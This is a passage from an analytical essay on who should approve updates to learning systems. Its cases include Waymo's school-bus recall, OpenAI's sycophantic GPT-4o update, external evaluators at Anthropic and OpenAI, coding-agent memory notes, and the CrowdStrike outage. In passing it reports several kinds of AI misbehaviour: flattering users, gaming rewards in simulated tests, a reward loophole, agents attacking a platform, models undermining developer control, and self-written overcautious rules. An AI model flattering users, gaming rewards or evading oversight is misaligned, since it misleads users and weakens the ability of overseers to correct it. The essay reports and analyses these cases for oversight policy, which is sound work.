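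| January 2026 | There has been "material improvement" since the update | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| November 2026 | There have been no citations since March | NHTSA is reviewing whether the repair worked |

The second statement appears in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo published no figures to support it. The recall report mentions a "successful validation" before the rollout but doesn't describe the tests or their results.

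Koopman tried to check the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's 200 cars committed 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, whereas he estimates that around 1% of Austin's human drivers get caught. This makes Waymo look about twelve times worse, but robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars. By NHTSA's estimates, 2,000 vehicles drive two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each, which is roughly four times what an average American car covers. Adjusting for that would leave Waymo about three times worse than human drivers per mile. The estimate is crude, because a robotaxi that works during the school run may meet many more buses per mile than a car that is parked at an office all day.

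The right figure is violations per stopped bus encountered. NHTSA asked in its December letter for the number of encounters and the exact software version each car was running during each incident. Anybody could use those two facts to work out whether the November update had helped, but neither is public.

Austin's own count does not establish whether the repair worked either. The district recorded five more violations between 20 November and mid-January, a period of about five school weeks, excluding holidays. That is about one a week, down from 1.5. If the repair had had no effect, there would still have been about a 24% chance of five or fewer violations in that time.

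Human drivers learn from fines. Koopman quotes Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police as saying that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not get a second one. A robotaxi fleet should be able to do better, because one successful repair can correct every car at once, though a failed one leaves the fault in all of them.

### What the recall query shows

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had solved the problem it was meant to fix. Such queries are routine, and two weeks earlier the regulator had opened one on a software update for frozen rear-view cameras in Ford pickups, after five owners complained that the update hadn't worked. The Waymo query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and could lead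 NHTSA to demand a wider recall.

Most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified came after the repair, but Bot Mutiny notes that the total is confidential. It must include incidents that the public has not heard about. Austin's count was 19 by 20 November and rose by only five over the next two months, so if NHTSA included the early Austin cases, it must also know of many later ones.

How bad this looks for the repair depends on when the regulator stopped counting. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update. If the count runs to November 2026, it covers about nine months of school after the update, so even a repair that prevented three-quarters of the incidents would leave slightly more after the update than before. But if most of the cases come from the answers Waymo owed in January 2026, the two periods are about the same length, and a majority after the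 update would mean that the repair achieved very little.

NHTSA did not formally ask whether the repair had worked until almost a year after Waymo installed it, though its first investigation was still open during that time. The district had come to doubt the repair within days, but for most of that year the cars kept running on Waymo's judgement that they were safe enough.

### Who could have stopped the cars

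Waymo could have suspended service around schools at any time, but it refused the school district's request to do so. Its Field Safety programme exists partly to make such suspensions, and the Safety Board sets the locations and mileage. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Pickford said that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment".

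Texas law prevents local bodies from regulating automated vehicles, so the district could make requests but not enforce them. A 2025 law that lets the state's motor vehicle department suspend driverless operators had not taken full effect. The district reported violations, published its videos and threatened to sue.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, also began by asking Waymo about its plans. On 24 November the head of its defects office emailed to ask whether the company had stopped operating at the times the district wanted, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The email may well have had some effect, since the Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, but it did not get the cars off the road during school hours. To force a stop, NHTSA would probably have had to go to court or complete a formal defect decision.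 California's motor vehicle department, which issues permits, did not have to do either when it took Waymo off the state's freeways a year later.

Waymo argued that it should keep operating because, according to the company, its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. The district wanted a pause of more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours, and more pedestrians might have been hurt if people had driven themselves during those hours. Nobody had been injured in any of these incidents.

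A low average injury rate would be a good argument against banning the cars from Austin. It is a much weaker argument about school buses, because it doesn't show that the cars are safe in the one situation where they were known to fail. Koopman would judge the cars one situation at a time. He argues that if they can't match the safety of a careful, capable human driver in a given situation, the company should remove that situation from the operating envelope.

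Waymo also had milder options than the one the district demanded. Koopman suggests that the cars could have avoided known bus stops at the scheduled times, or treated every stopped school bus as though it were loading. The district has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016, so the information was available. These measures would have meant some detours and some unnecessary waiting behind parked buses. Waymo has not said whether it considered them. When its cars drove into freeway construction zones six months later, it did restrict freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to its NHTSA recall notice.

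### Countries that check some updates first

Other countries require permission for at least some updates before a manufacturer can install them.

| Rules | Who makes the first decision | Updates that need permission |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | The manufacturer | Normally none |
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer | Those that affect an approved system |
| China | The manufacturer, which files every update with the industry ministry | Those that change approved technical parameters, and those to automated driving at level 3 or above |

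Many countries, including those of the European Union, use type approval, in which a public authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Software updates make this harder because they can change a car after the authority has examined it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this in two stages. First, the authority audits the manufacturer's procedure for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Then, for each update, the manufacturer determines whether the change affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must apply for an extended or new approval; otherwise, it records its reasoning and releases the update.

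As with an FDA change control plan, the company decides whether it needs to ask for approval. But the authority has not agreed to a list of future changes, so the company has less to check its decision against. The regulation also requires a car to return to its earlier software, or to a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. This would not help if an update installed correctly but made the car drive past stopped school buses.

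These rules probably would not have stopped Waymo's August release. A manufacturer could honestly conclude that a new way of predicting what other road users will do is a routine improvement that leaves the approved functions unchanged. Even if Waymo had applied for approval, the authority would have found the fault only if someone had thought to test the new prediction method beside a stopped school bus.

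In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on new draft rules for automated driving that would put more weight on what happens after approval. The rules would require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, physical tests, and monitoring of the vehicles in use, with reports to the authority. A parallel version is meant for countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. For a fault like Waymo's, the duty to monitor and report could matter more than the first examination, because the authority would get the incident counts without a separate investigation.

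In Europe, Tesla sought approval from the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, for a driver assistance system that doesn't fit the existing rules. The system, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance of this general kind. For functions that the rules don't allow for, EU law lets one country grant a provisional approval if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is valid only in that country at first. Other countries can choose to accept it, and it extends to the whole EU only if the European Commission agrees. The manufacturer has to submit later updates that affect the approved system to the authority, so a company used to releasing new versions every few weeks has to plan its releases around approvals.

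China sorts updates by what they change. Under a 2022 notice from its industry ministry, a manufacturer can install an update soon after filing it if the update doesn't affect safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection. If it does, the manufacturer must submit test evidence, and if it alters the vehicle's approved technical parameters, the manufacturer must get the new parameters approved first. Updates to automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car drives without constant supervision at least some of the time, need the ministry's approval. An update that removes a safety defect also counts as a recall, as it does in the United States.

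Of these systems, only China's would clearly have required permission for the August release, regardless of how important Waymo considered it. Officials would still have needed the right test to find the fault. They would also have had to approve the repair, and if that had taken four weeks, Austin would have recorded about six more violations at its usual rate, even if the repair worked perfectly. A company can avoid such violations by keeping its cars away from school buses while it waits, which requires no new software and no update approval under any of these rules.

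## Who approves updates to language models that learn from users

No regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve a chatbot update before users get it. The company tests the update and decides whether to release it, much as Waymo does with its cars, but a chatbot update can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter people, even though some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

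### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. Engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, which used several reward signals to score the model's responses.

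The April candidate added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Invented numbers show how two harmless changes can do this. Say a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings get a share $w$ of the total weight, training favours the flattering reply when

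$$0.4(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.7(1-w) + 0.5w, \quad \text{so} \quad w > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

Two changes that each give ratings a quarter of the weight leave the candid reply ahead when engineers test them separately. Together they give ratings half the weight, and the flattering reply comes out ahead.

The updated GPT-4o did more than pay compliments. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

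### Four gates and no test for flattery

The candidate had passed through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
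| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

A bad result on the safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

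The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up ratings. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training produces more of it, and the test counts their approval as a success. The test was also poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

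The testers' warning was vague. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few experts were uneasy. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

It is easier to see in hindsight that the testers' doubts mattered. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. If they object to half of all updates, letting any objection stop a release would block many improvements. But instead of launching or rejecting the update, OpenAI could have kept it with its small test group for another week while someone worked out what was bothering the testers and wrote a test for it, and neither account gives a reason it had to launch sooner.

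The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour for every launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. OpenAI didn't specify in the promise who would give the approval or how strong an objection would have to be to block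 a launch.

The company has since kept at least part of this commitment. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had given sycophantic replies to 14.5% of prompts designed to elicit flattery, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models. Neither announcement included a score that would stop a launch, so outsiders can't tell whether an uneasy tester could block one today.

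Users' preferences still have a lot of influence. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days because so many people protested.

### When a changed model needs a new evaluation

About a week before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI launched its o3 model, the first release under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Under this policy for severe risks, the company tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model could become far more sycophantic without triggering anything in the policy.

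Three documents show how differently a rule can define the point at which a changed model needs a new evaluation:

| Document | What triggers a new evaluation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't cover | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
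| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024 version) | A gain equivalent to four times the effective training compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Good reason to think a change has seriously weakened the company's case that the risks are acceptable | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

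Anthropic has since revised its policy and now publishes Risk Reports on its models from time to time.

The EU code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The chapter gives further training after release as an example of a change that may call for a new assessment. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The AI Office receives the company's report but doesn't have to approve it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

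Whether a series of small updates triggers a new evaluation depends on which earlier version the company compares each one with. Suppose a rule requires a new evaluation after a 20% gain in some dangerous capability, and every update adds 5%. If the company compares each version with the one before it, no update triggers the rule. If it compares each version with the last one it fully evaluated, the fourth update triggers the rule, because $1.05^4 \approx 1.22$. This is the same problem as bio-creep, except that a dangerous capability rises instead of performance falling.

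Anthropic's six-month rule counted accumulated improvements even if no single one was large. The EU code also has a fixed point of comparison, the company's existing case that the risks are acceptable. It also generally requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, but that helps only if somebody measures the gains.

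The company still has to recognise that a change matters. OpenAI expected its April update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance. Had the EU code existed then, OpenAI would probably have judged in good faith that the update needed no new assessment. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the code always requires companies to assess, but the definition is about strategically distorting what people believe or do, which only awkwardly describes a chatbot that agrees with everyone.

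A company that retrains another company's model has even more freedom to update it. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, it normally takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining on a few weeks of user ratings would rarely use nearly that much.

### What outside reviewers may do

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model through the access its maker chose to give them. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

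Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six-member team's conclusions. The company can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

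METR's first reports under the arrangement came out three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

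The evaluators used their freedom to disagree in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An internal board might have settled that question privately. But METR published its view 16 weeks after 15 July. A reviewer who takes that long can correct a company's account of its models, but can't approve each update before it takes effect.

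OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more details.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
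| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on rewards | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
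| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce also warns that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

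None of the announced terms gives an assessor the power to approve or block an update. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the assessor's job as checking that companies keep their safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess models and training pipelines. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has close social ties to AI companies, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take back. The point about authority is correct, but it understates the value of the right to publish, since a company that ignores a warning now risks having to explain itself after the warning is published. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a middle position, that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

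Transluce is the assessor that comes closest to being able to stop an update. It can't block a release itself, but it can take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved.

Most of OpenAI's assessors would probably never have looked at the update that made GPT-4o flattering, because the first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use, not on routine changes to ChatGPT's personality. Transluce might have helped, because somebody reviewing the company's list of tests could have noticed that none measured sycophancy. The public might still have learned of the finding late. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems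 before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security hole, but less so for a flaw that users could protect themselves against if they knew about it.

### Learning that changes no weights

A chatbot can learn from a user without retraining. ChatGPT stores facts about people and draws on them in later conversations. OpenAI found that in some cases this memory worsened ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A release candidate can therefore behave well in a test with an empty memory and worse with a user who has confided in the chatbot for a year.

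Coding agents take this further by writing instructions for themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained such a feature in early 2026. If a programmer tells it that it used the wrong command to run a project's tests, it can save the right one in a text file, and the software loads notes from that file at the start of later sessions. This changes the product's behaviour without anyone changing the model's weights or installing a new version, so a model with frozen weights is no longer a locked model in the full sense.

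When an agent saves a note about a failure, the only approver is usually the user, who can read, edit or delete the file but may never open it. This is often good enough, because a bad note affects only one project and the user can easily undo it by deleting a line. But a note can be too general. An agent that once broke a project by updating a software library might write "never update libraries", and then leave a security hole open for months.

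GitHub built an automatic check into the memory it introduced for its coding assistant, Copilot, in January 2026. Each stored memory cites the lines of code that support it. Before using a memory, the agent checks those lines, and it corrects or discards the memory if they no longer support it. Unused memories expire after 28 days. The check works well for facts such as "these three files must have the same version number", but it can't verify a preference or a rule of thumb, which has no line of code to check against.

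Version 2 of OpenAI's framework covers significant new features that make an earlier evaluation out of date, and the EU code covers material changes in what a model can do, such as access to new tools. Either could require a new assessment when a company first adds memory to a product. Neither requires approval for each note that the model saves, and nobody could review millions of notes a day.

The maker can still test what the notes do in combination. Before releasing a new model, it could run the model both with empty memory files and with a sample of real ones, used with their owners' consent. This matters because notes outlast the model that wrote them. A user may have told an old, overcautious model to stop asking for confirmation, and a less cautious successor following the same instruction would delete files without asking.

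An agent's notes need more care when a whole team shares them, because one programmer's correction will change how the agent works for everyone else. If the team keeps the notes in the same repository as its code, it can require a colleague to review each change, as it would for a change to the program.

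## Where human approval belongs and who should give it

A person's approval is worth more at some points in the pipeline than at others. A programmer can read a coding agent's note and judge whether it makes sense, but the reviewer of a retrained model has to rely on test results, which depend on data, rewards and tests that other people chose earlier.

### What a reviewer can see at each gate

| Gate | What the reviewer can see | Errors the gate can stop | What delay costs |
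|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Samples of recorded failures, and the rules for keeping or discarding them | Wrong labels, missing conditions, discarded failures | Repairs wait, and the data slowly go out of date |
| Reward | A formula or scoring instructions | Incentives to flatter, hurry or avoid hard tasks | Little, unless the current reward is already doing harm |
| Release | Test results for the old and new versions | Regressions that the tests cover | A known fault stays in use |
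| Envelope | The proposed limits and the record so far | Use in conditions where nobody has evidence | New customers wait, and keep whatever they use now |
| Pipeline | The whole procedure, including who may change it | Checks that share a blind spot, slow decline over many updates | The first release waits, but later ones need not |

Data rules and rewards are often short enough to read, and a reviewer can ask how a model might exploit them. A reviewer could have found Composer's loophole before training began by asking what reward it would get for deliberately making an invalid tool call. The loophole would have been much harder to spot at the release gate, because the new version would have differed only slightly from the last one. The right question is easier to think of in hindsight, though, and a real reward has many terms to ask about.

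A reviewer of the delivery robots' field data could check every label and still miss most of the incidents with pedestrians, unless the data include a random sample of ordinary trips.

The release gate is still necessary because it is the first point where anyone can see how the data, reward and training work together. The parts of the GPT-4o update had looked fine separately. But a person who only reads the scores adds little to an automatic check of the same scores. To add more, the reviewer has to use the model or suggest a test that nobody has run.

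Human judgement is well suited to deciding whether to widen a system's operating envelope. The proposal is easy to understand, such as letting the robots go out in heavy rain. The evidence is usually thin, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. Waiting for approval is often tolerable too, although it does more harm if the present alternative is worse than the system, as a tired human driver may be.

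Someone who approves the pipeline can notice that the robot company uses the same filter to select its training and test images. That approval goes out of date when engineers change the filter, so it has to come with a rule about who may change which parts of the pipeline.

### Who knows enough, and who can refuse

| Approver | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Power to refuse |
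|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Only what its authors thought to measure | Immune to persuasion, but the engineers may have written it | Minutes to hours | None, so a person has to own the pass mark | Complete, until someone changes the pass mark |
| Engineering team | The most detailed | The least | Hours | To its managers | Real, but refusing delays its own work |
| Internal safety board | Broad, mostly from reports | Partial, since the company employs its members | Days or weeks | To the company, and indirectly to courts and regulators | Strong, if managers can't overrule it |
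| Operator | How the system behaves on its own site | Good if it didn't build the system, though it may depend on it | Minutes to stop, weeks to test | To its patients or customers | Only over its own site |
| Regulator | Many companies, but less about each product | High | Weeks to months | To the law and the public | Legal, but often only after release |
| People exposed to the risk | What the failures are like | High | Slow, unless they have a direct channel | To nobody in particular | Usually none |

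The people who know most about a change are usually the least independent. The engineer who repaired the robots' kerb detection knows that the training data contain no snow, but may be under pressure to return the robots to service by a date promised to a customer. A regulator doesn't have that pressure, but may not know to ask about snow. For small changes, an engineer from another team is a useful compromise, because that person can follow the technical argument and has less to lose by rejecting the change.

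Having good evidence about an update is separate from having the power to refuse it. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are advisers because they can't block an update. Austin's school district was also an adviser, since it could only ask Waymo to stop.

### A person for every release

A rule that a human must approve every release sounds like the safest choice. At one release every five hours, Cursor would produce 8,760 ÷ 5 = 1,752 versions of Composer in a year. The work this would create depends on how closely someone looks at each:

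| Time per release | Review hours a year | Full-time reviewers, at 1,700 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 438 | 0.3 |
| 2 hours | 3,504 | 2.1 |
| 8 hours | 14,016 | 8.2 |

Cursor could afford any of these. Releases would also arrive at night and on weekends, so keeping one reviewer on duty all week would take more than four people. A two-hour review would lengthen the cycle from five hours to seven, and an eight-hour review would lengthen it to thirteen. The delay would be inconvenient because the method learns best from fresh reactions, but the method would still be possible.

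The reviewers might not notice a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may reflect which testers reached 50 requests, because hasty people get through more of them.

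An automatic classifier, which sorts commands into safe and risky ones, blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic, the vendor, conducted this study and used it to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. A release review also takes longer than a click and happens less often. The study is better evidence about routine sign-off than about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, because no comparison group judged the same commands from a human colleague.

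Figures from real use support this. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for larger pieces of work. Many of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people still seem to engage more with proposals that they can read and that come less often. Constant requests also lead people to turn off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

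Suppose one Composer release in a hundred has a serious fault that the tests missed, which would be 17 or 18 releases a year. Reviewers who did as well as the testers would stop two or three of them. If they also refused 3% of the good releases, they would block about 52 good releases a year. The rates come from a different task, so this is only an illustration. It shows how a company could have a person sign off on every release and still let most of the faults through, in which case the signature would mainly identify someone to blame.

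### What external approval did for ordinary software

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research team at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* sorted respondents into performance groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed formal approval from an external body or a senior manager.

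The survey found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did support the possibility that extra approvals slow a team down, so the team releases larger batches less often and each batch carries more risk. A reviewer who gets forty changes at once will also find it harder to tell which of them caused a bad result.

The figure of 2.6 overstates the case against external approval because two of the four measures concern speed, so even a perfect approval process would count against a team if it took a week. The finding about failed changes matters more here, but DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that respondents estimated their own failure rates in wide bands, the best of which was 0–15%. A board that cut failures from 12% to 3% would not have changed the answer. A failed change also counted the same whether it slowed a web page or shut down a hospital's records.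 The question about an "external body" gave a manager as an example, so the survey didn't single out expert outside review.

The researchers recruited almost 1,000 participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the sample probably leaned towards people who already liked these methods. Everyone answered at one point in time, so the direction of cause is unclear. Some companies may have introduced approval boards because their releases kept failing, and DORA observes that organizations often respond to problems this way.

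A second survey, Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, linked effective change management with approval processes that were less rigid and much less manual. The firms that did best also automated more of their testing, so the testing, rather than the approval process, may explain their results.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change, rather than the engineer who made it approving it alone, that automatic tests look for faults, and that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake. Approval boards would stop inspecting individual changes and concentrate on improving the process and on trade-offs such as speed against business risk. This is reasonable advice for Composer, but the survey behind it covered ordinary software and provides very little evidence on whether an outside body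 should approve changes to a driverless car.

### The case for approving every change from outside

Where a failure could kill someone, even a poor reviewer may be worth having. Let $q$ be the chance that a release contains a severe hidden fault, $c$ the share of such faults that a review catches, $H$ the harm one would do, and $D$ the total cost of the review, including the harm done while people wait. The review is worthwhile if

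$$q\,c\,H > D.$$

Suppose one release in a thousand has such a fault, the fault would do $100 million of harm, and reviewers catch only 13.6% of these faults, the same share as the testers. Each review then prevents $13,600 of expected harm, enough to pay for several days of expert work. If the fault would do only $100,000 of harm, each review prevents $13.60 of expected harm.

The case for human approval is stronger when the tests are weak. Federico Cassano of Cursor told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a simulated environment and then try tricks there to earn more reward. A candidate could therefore pass a simulated test and behave differently in use. Automatic approval is only as good as the tests, and the company that wrote them may be less likely than others to notice what they leave out.

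Commercial pressure also counts against internal approval. A company earns money from an early release and doesn't bear all the harm of a bad one. Even an honest safety board may become easier to persuade after hearing repeated arguments for a launch. The members of an outside body with legal power can refuse a release without losing a bonus, and a company that expects their questions may test more thoroughly before it applies.

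The case for outside approval is good, but it depends on whether the outsiders can check the system for themselves. If they read only the company's results, they inherit its blind spots. They need their own test cases or direct access to the system, and enough time to use them. Their review also adds a delay, which keeps any old fault in use for longer.

Outside approval of each change is therefore easiest to defend when releases are few, the first failure may be irreversible, and a restriction can protect people during the review. Requiring it for every change to such a product would be excessive. A robotaxi company, for example, shouldn't need a regulator's permission to correct a spelling mistake on the passenger screen. Someone has to decide which changes need outside approval, and the obvious ways of deciding can go badly wrong.

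### The file that crashed 8.5 million computers

The security company CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a small file of new patterns for the software to look for, and Windows computers around the world began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Those affected included airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres.

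CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input. The definition for this type of pattern listed 21 inputs, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier patterns had a wildcard in the 21st place, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. When one of the new patterns required a specific value there, the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

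An automatic validator had passed the file because it also expected 21 inputs. The 12 automated test cases and the stress test in March all used the wildcard. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of four earlier patterns of this type among the reasons for releasing the new ones. But none of the four had used the 21st input, so their success was not evidence about it.

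CrowdStrike already had a careful process for changes to its program code. It tested new code on its own computers, then gave it to early adopters, and only then released it generally. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed the pattern files as configuration data, which did not go through this process, so customers who delayed new code still received new pattern files immediately. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that the company released 10 to 12 such updates a day and sent each one to all customers at once.

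CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Those that had already crashed needed someone to restart them and delete the file, at first by hand, so the rollback took days for some customers. About 99% of the affected software was running again by 29 July.

The safest way to sort changes is therefore by the worst harm they could do, how many people they could affect at once, and how long those people would need to recover, regardless of how the file is labeled. In a learning system, the system prompt, a map edit, an alarm threshold and the weights in a reward formula may all be labeled as data, but each can change how every copy of the product behaves. A complete retraining may need less scrutiny than any of them if the company installs it on one robot with an employee walking beside it.

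This kind of sorting can fail too. CrowdStrike had designed its software to cope with bad files, so its engineers might well have rated the new file harmless. Whoever rates a change should assume that the safeguards around it will fail.

The CrowdStrike outage supports testing each file before release, but it doesn't show that a human should have approved each one. At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike would have released about 40,000 over ten years. A member of Congress put the cost of the outage in the billions, and if it was $2 billion, that is $50,000 per update. A check that reliably prevented the crash would have been worth almost that much each time, even if it found nothing in every other update. But a tired reviewer would have seen a file much like the previous four and might have missed the fault. Loading the file on an ordinary Windows computer would very probably have revealed it within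 minutes. CrowdStrike now handles these files as it handles code, with internal trials and a staged rollout.

### A tiered arrangement to test

These findings suggest that people should make fewer, larger decisions. The arrangement below is a proposal. Companies already use parts of it, but that does not show that the whole would work.

| Change | Who approves it | What the approver needs |
|---|---|---|
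| Retraining under the same data rules, reward, tests and envelope | Automatic tests, within preset limits | Results inside the limits, a staged rollout and a rollback that works |
| A new data rule, reward or test | A named person outside the team that proposed it | A written reason, and results under both the old and the new rule |
| A wider envelope | A safety board, and also a regulator if failure could seriously injure the public | Evidence from the new conditions |
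| All changes since the original version | The board, at set intervals | A direct comparison with the original and with the best later version |

These are the usual tiers, but a change of any kind moves to a higher tier if its worst effect is severe. For some products, such as the robotaxi discussed below, this leaves no changes in the automatic tier.

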